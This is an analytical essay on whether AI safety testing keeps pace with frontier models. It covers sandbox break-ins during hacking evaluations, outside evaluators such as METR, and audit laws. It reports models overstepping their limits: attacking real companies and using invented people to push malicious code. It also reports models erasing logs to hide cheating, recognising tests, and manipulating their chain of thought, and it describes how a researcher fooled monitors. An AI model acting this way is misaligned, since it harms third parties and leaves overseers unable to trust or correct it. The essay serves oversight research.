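The faulty set-ups let the models reach real companies but do not fully explain why the models attacked them. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, it also cited two faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

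### Whether haste or staffing was to blame

Neither company mentions haste or a shortage of testers in its explanation. Anthropic blames the misunderstanding with Irregular and the lack of checks that would have exposed it. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that too little red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he did not point to a specific case. Attributing the incidents to haste or understaffing is therefore an inference.

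The inference is plausible for OpenAI, which appears to have been in a hurry. It restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of a server, before anyone in charge understood how the agents were working together. About six weeks after disclosing the break-in, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. However, the time between an incident and a release does not show how long a model was tested, and the on-call staff who let a test continue in June may have had plenty of time and misjudged what they saw.

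For Anthropic, the better explanation is that nobody thought the tests were dangerous. In April, before any of this came to light, it had begun a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. A test with only fictional targets had seemed low-risk. NASA made a similar mistake when it classed the rehearsal that killed three astronauts as non-hazardous because the rocket had no fuel.

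Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the tests were over. A random 5% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs. Searching all the runs took the company two days, and it had the means to do this months earlier.

OpenAI also had safeguards that it deliberately left out of the tests. It later ran the automatic review system that monitors models in its products on records from the incident, and the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Models were also over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. In the terms used for the earlier cases, leaving out such safeguards is an exemption. The reason was sound, because a safeguard that stops a model from hacking also hides how well it can hack.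 But a company can monitor a test, and stop it when the model leaves the sandbox, without interfering with what the model does inside.

Rapid growth may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments its reviews missed helped make its models reckless. OpenAI likewise found that cheating increased during the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's backlog in checking environments is documented, but its link to the break-ins is still a hypothesis.

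Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic needs to fix its operations and probably can. If the problems go well beyond operations, he writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), "things look rather grim for everyone". Better sandboxes would not fix tests that no longer measure what they should.

### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers compare models. It is useful only while models fail some of the tasks. If one model solves 39 of 40 hacking challenges and the next solves all 40, testers cannot tell whether the second is slightly better or vastly better. A low score helps to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but after a perfect score the company needs a harder test to find out how capable the model is.

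Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a benchmark of this size. Little more than a year later, it was testing whether models could find previously unknown security flaws. According to Constantin (2026) in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Armadin sells simulated attacks, which compete with benchmarks, but the pattern Slater describes matches Anthropic's need for new tests.

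AI companies have plenty of money to pay experts to write harder tasks, but the tasks take time to write and check, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Software can check a puzzle with a known answer in a second. Testers who want to know whether a model could break into a well-defended company have to build something that resembles one, let the model work on it for a long time, and then find out how it succeeded.

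Harder tests are also more dangerous to run. They have to be realistic, and some need an internet connection. They reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. The model in the sandbox may also be better at hacking than any the company has built before. The test in OpenAI's incident measured whether models could exploit real software flaws, and the agents treated the sandbox as another obstacle.

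Cheating also makes the scores less informative. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could solve the tasks themselves, but the agents searched for the solutions. A model that finds the answers gets a high score whether or not it could have done the work, so testers have to read the records to interpret the score. This takes much longer than counting correct answers.

### Models that recognise a test

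Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave well in the test and differently in use. It may do this without planning to deceive anyone, having learned that certain kinds of task come with certain expectations.

A test reveals less when the model recognises it. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If testers run 1,000 tests and the model recognises none of them, they should see about ten harmful actions. If it recognises 95% of them, the expected number falls to 0.5, and the testers will most likely see none. Running 20,000 tests would raise the expected number back to ten, and a rich company can afford that. But if the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the problem. The testers would need more realistic tests or a way to examine what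 the model believes.

Anthropic's incidents show that models consider whether their surroundings are real and can mistake real systems for a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had first reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised that its target was real and carried on. The newest model had already broken in when it reached the same conclusion, but it then stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

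The cases also show how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Testers learn little about how a model would act in a real situation if it attacks a company it believes is fictional, or if it behaves well because it suspects a test. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model what it should not do instead of describing its surroundings. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains valid even when someone has left a connection open. Anthropic's researchers are also rerunning the incidents with small changes and examining the models' internal workings to find out what the models believed.

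Reading a model's chain of thought used to be one of the best ways to learn its intentions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". According to Kahn, GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its own chain of thought, and some models can complete complicated tasks without writing one out. Gioino reports that Chan was also concerned that the tests companies publish may not have represented how the companies were using the models. A fixed test can therefore become less useful as models change, even if its tasks remain difficult.

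### Using AI agents as testers

The best argument against expecting a testing gap at AI companies is that agents can now do much of the testing. If so, testing capacity depends much less on experts who take years to train and more on computing power, which these companies can buy in large quantities. None of the organizations in the earlier booms, including NASA, could expand testing by copying their best inspectors.

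There is good evidence that automation has increased the amount of checking. Anthropic used software to search 141,006 test records in two days. A person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 11 working years. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI studied its models' behaviour in millions of past runs. Both companies use their models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and both now have monitors that can act while an agent is still working.

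Agents do 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, according to Kahn. But that figure covers research in general, and most of the work may go into building better models. If agents speed up building as much as testing, each system gets no more testing than before, and people have many more decisions to make.

Automated testing has struggled with those decisions. More than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Anthropic's automated monitors found flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly cleared some of them. More computing power would have produced more warnings for the same reviewers. Monitors with fewer false alarms would help more, and Anthropic is trying to build them.

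AI monitors may also not be good enough. Gioino reports that Chan called the tools investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating. Their chain of thought showed this openly, so a monitor that read it could catch them, but this would not work on a model whose chain of thought left such reasoning out. Pachocki expects AI progress to be "increasingly bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

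Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, which OpenAI had itself traced after a report from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its later reviews were better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Software was extremely good at finding more cases of a known problem, but the earlier monitoring, also largely automated, had either missed the problem or produced warnings that people did not understand. Automation has so far expanded measurement much more than judgement, and the early cases, where it was most needed, depended on judgement.

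The remaining human work will shrink if models become better than people at deciding what to test and what a result means. Companies would then have to decide whether to trust a model's evaluation of another model that may be just as capable and may have learned similar habits from similar training. They could put separate teams in charge of the monitoring models, train those models differently and test them with planted faults, but each of these steps requires people who are not busy with the next release.

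### What another year or two could achieve

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He argued that spending an extra year or two on making models reliably follow human intentions, before they reach critical levels of ability, "could greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He would use the time for testing and evaluation, better operations, training, and research into models' inner workings. According to Ball, Amodei wants a wider range of evaluations because more capable models get better at seeming well behaved while hiding real problems.

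This judgement covers all four areas together. Amodei does not quantify the reduction in risk or say how much of it would come from evaluations. He argues that extra time has become more valuable. When others first proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models provide plenty of examples.

Amodei is asking for time, even though his company is rich. A company can spend more on testing without waiting for anyone else, but if it slows down alone, it may lose customers to its rivals. Amodei wants the companies to slow down together so that none gives up its commercial advantage. Pachocki, who works for Anthropic's main competitor, also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He sees one strong reason to keep building smarter models quickly, because they could help defend against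 dangerous AI.

Others think a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) argues that very low risk would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research, and that this would require an agreement with China. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can point to a past case in which researchers solved a comparable problem, so the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence.

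Anthropic has so far committed to a much smaller delay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) reports this pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Häggström considers a case with six more generations of Claude, in which the waits would total 12 weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that outside evaluators have begun to work inside the company, and proposes laws on testing and auditing.

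Two weeks is long enough to run many automated tests. But it is only slightly longer than the 11 days OpenAI's agents spent on the internet in July before an alarm led to their discovery, and much shorter than the roughly three months that Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed.

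## Outside evaluators of AI models: money, staff and access

Outside evaluators are the public institutes, non-profits and firms that test AI models they did not build. There are few of them, and they depend on the AI companies for access. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic missed the break-in when it searched its test records in July, but found it in August because it was assembling records to share with METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

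### Who they are and who pays them

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and builds simulated company networks for them to attack. The government set up the institute's forerunner in 2023 with an initial £100 million, which was more than Anthropic's revenue that year. By 2025 Anthropic's revenue had grown at least ninetyfold.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, when it had a different name. Jake Taylor, who helped to establish the federal effort in 2023, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium at launch. But its evaluators needed to work inside the AI companies, and the "small, excellent team" had neither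 the funding nor the access to do so. Taylor now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and may gain from new demand for testing. The account of the early years is more credible than most because Taylor admits to a mistake in it.

METR studies what AI agents can do without help and whether companies could keep control of them. Apollo Research, a London organisation, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or test them. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Some evaluators are ordinary businesses, such as the consulting firm Accenture and Irregular, which ran the tests behind Anthropic's break-ins.

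METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. The pseudonymous critic SE Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees and that its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme run by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic took in that much about every nine hours at its 2025 rate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that 35 people cannot meaningfully check a company that employs thousands.

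An evaluator's headcount is best judged against the work its staff have to cover, because an evaluator does not have to repeat all of a company's work. Between March and November 2026, METR published at least eight substantial reviews, evaluations and investigations of AI companies or their models. One covered four companies, and another examined OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has also placed six employees inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at four companies would take up 24 of METR's 35 people, and some of the 35 work on operations, policy or software rather than evaluation.

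### Competing for testers

METR does not seem to lack applicants. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions strong interest from candidates. METR hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and several engineers who had been its contractors. METR wrote the report for donors, whom it thanks, so it was unlikely to dwell on people who left or turned down an offer. Still, the report is evidence that more money can buy some extra testing capacity fairly quickly.

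Pay is a bigger obstacle for a government. In 2025 the top grade in the UK institute's job advertisements paid £145,000, a high salary in the British civil service, but AI companies can also offer shares. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between September 2025 and February 2026, so shares worth $500,000 grew to more than $1 million, ignoring dilution. An outside evaluator cannot match this without losing its independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the criterion that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Goolsbee found that employers outside a boom have to pay the boom's wages, which is especially hard for evaluators because of this restriction.

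The companies can also reassign far more people than evaluators can. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, more than four times METR's entire staff.

People move in both directions between AI companies and outside organizations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a major funder of non-profit work on AI, and now works at Anthropic. These moves spread expertise, which evaluators need because much of what is known about how frontier models behave is known only inside the companies. They also create the personal ties that critics object to.

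Some of the skills that evaluations require are scarce everywhere. A biology evaluation needs someone who knows which steps in growing a pathogen are hard, and a hacking evaluation needs someone who can tell a new attack from a lucky guess. The Pentagon, security firms and the AI companies want many of the same people. Some government work also requires a security clearance, which the United States seldom gives to foreigners. For example, evaluators will need one to work with the classified benchmark of hacking ability that a 2026 US executive order created to define which frontier models the order covers.

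Training programmes enlarge the pool of potential staff. In MATS, one of the best known, newcomers spend about three months doing AI safety research with an experienced mentor. But AI companies recruit from the same programmes, and three months is too short to learn when to distrust a result that looks good.

METR has grown during the funding surge, partly because of donors made rich by the AI boom, and the evidence above does not show that the surge has shrunk outside evaluators. The likelier problem, as in the capacity model, is that evaluators are growing more slowly than the number, ability and internal use of AI models.

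### What METR concluded about Anthropic in October

In 2026 Anthropic has twice published a long argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. These include that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. The section also lists its limitations, including the chance that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review of the argument by Claude.

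On 20 October, METR's human reviewers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own for the review, and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

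The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

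This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that the risk is low" would imply. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, a more capable successor needs a new safety argument. The withheld examples also show why access matters, since an equally expert reader who saw only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research.

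### More access, less to publish

METR's access has varied a good deal from one assessment to the next, and so has what it could tell the public.

| Published in 2026 | What METR could examine | What the companies withheld from readers | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: AI agents inside four companies | The most capable internal models and private information about their use | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR said so | Agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but not hide a large one from an active investigation |
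| October: misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November: AI's effect on research at Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk from July's models low, but they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

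METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes. A real model has to do much of its planning in writing that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider could not have learned this by sending prompts to the public version of Claude.

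For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR still more information. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that mattered most to METR. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

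Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since anyone worried about a race between AI companies should not want METR to publish methods that could speed it up. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to weigh it. The redactions therefore leave readers without a second opinion from another expert where it would be most useful.

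METR wrote in the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that July's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing to investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

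Deep access also makes an evaluator a target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A small evaluator that holds several companies' secrets needs much better defences than its size would suggest, and it has to fund them from the same budget as its testing.

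Outside evaluations also lag behind the systems they cover. METR's study of the four companies covered the month to 16 March but came out on 19 May. In it, METR warned that rogue deployments robust enough to resist shutdown would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. Its November review judged models from mid-July. Taylor compares this kind of evaluation to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which reveals that the chip has failed but not which step went wrong. METR also thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than a single examination of each model at release. Embedded staff could make these assessments faster, though the report would still have to go through redaction.

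### Can a guest be an inspector?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR works in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment because the company invited it. METR can publish, but it can't order Anthropic to delay a model or hand over a document.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It accepts free model use that could be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, paid for the RAND programme that gave METR $10 million.

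These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from a financial audit. The free model use is the least worrying, since donors would otherwise have to pay an AI company to test its products. The donors' stake in Anthropic is harder to dismiss. However, METR has published conclusions that its host is unlikely to have welcomed, and the phrase "far from adequate" suggests it is willing to criticize. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a finding would prevent a major Anthropic release, so METR's record is good evidence of its honesty but only weak evidence of its power over the company.

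More evaluators would reduce reliance on any one of them. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its outside evaluations, amid questions about the field's independence and the state of the science. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face could gain from a larger role for evaluators, but she is right about repeatable tests, because evaluators also make mistakes.

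### Two faulty tests at the UK institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model's safeguards were off, as usual, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute says no harm resulted.

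Irregular's test machines had been online because of a misunderstanding, but the UK institute had put its machines online deliberately, so extra testers following the same practice would have made the same mistake. Finding the misbehaviour did not require a large staff either. Nine of the 43 runs were bad, so someone who read ten records at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one bad run. The institute published an account on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

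Its follow-up work revealed more than the original exercise. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes replaying the scenario with changes. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A replay alone can't settle this, since a model that recognises the test would behave well under either explanation.

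The second error came to light on 1 December, when the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. But a mistake in the set-up had given the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the result does not show how often they would have succeeded from the planned starting point. It may also overstate the danger to a company with an alert security team, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

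Even so, few organisations could have built that test. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research to get through. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. As recently as April, a small, weakly defended network built by the institute still challenged the best models. The institute has built harder tests about as fast as models have beaten the old ones, which AI companies have struggled to do.

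Both errors were in how the test was built rather than how the score was interpreted. A second team might have caught them by rebuilding each exercise from a written description. Mature laboratories do this kind of check routinely, but it is easy to skip when every available expert is busy with the next model. It is not known whether haste played any part at the institute.

### Audits required by law

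A law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so. Other parts of the law take effect at the start of 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. These rules create more work for company staff and state officials than for auditors. A reporting deadline also does little until the company notices the incident, which took about seven months in Anthropic's earliest case.

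Whether there will be enough auditors for Illinois depends on how many people an audit needs and what it has to establish. Suppose ten developers qualify and each audit takes six people half a year. The work would require 30 full-time auditors, nearly as many people as METR employs in total. That is a tiny number compared with the accounting profession, and a few years of hiring could supply it if the job were mainly to check documents.

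An auditor might check only whether a developer followed its own published rules, for example whether it ran the tests it promised and whether the right person approved the release. Consulting and accounting firms already do this sort of work in other industries, and could learn enough about AI to do it here. Judging whether the rules make the models safe is far harder because there is no agreed method or standard for it, and training more auditors would not fix that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

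The law could also change before the first audit. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced much state law with federal rules, and Mowshowitz thought it might be no better than passing nothing. A firm deciding today whether to train auditors for 2028 has to guess whether audits will still be required. Meanwhile, there is some voluntary demand. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

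### Public tests, accredited testers and pooled money

Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of standard tests alongside its classified ones. CAISI would start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic media, where NIST already has working groups. Engineers embedded with the companies would build the tests, and Congress would pay for them. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy an AI system unless it came with evidence of what the tests had checked, how they had checked it and how uncertain the results were. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995.

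The usual objection to public tests is that they teach an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptography settled this long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison is only partly sound. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because the key is still secret, but an AI test stops being informative once developers have trained a model on the questions, even unintentionally. Evaluators could get most of the benefit of openness by publishing their methods and results while keeping the tasks private and replacing them often, though writing new tasks takes scarce specialists away from other work.

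The encryption scheme is a better model for accreditation. Vendors pay private laboratories to test their products, but the government decides which laboratories qualify and reviews their results. A similar arrangement for AI would let companies pay for audits without choosing the examiner's standards. It would also give Illinois a list of recognised auditors. But officials could accredit people in today's methods, which may be out of date within a year, and the paperwork could favour large consulting firms over small groups of specialists.

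Cotra wants outside investigators to generate new evidence about how companies manage their models before anyone sets standards, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to form their own view. Competitors could then copy what works, and the public could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that staff time and trade secrets limit this. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include the prompts it had used. The heavily redacted November assessment came six weeks after Cotra's essay.

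Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading AI companies would fund together. It would test models that companies, including his own, volunteered, up to 30 days before release. With pooled funding, unlike separate contracts, a single company could not punish an unwelcome finding by taking its business elsewhere. But the companies as a group would still have an interest in mild tests, and Taylor objects that the plan puts the measuring inside the institutions being measured. The proposal is modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. If the AI body lacked those two features, a company that disliked the tests could stop volunteering its models.
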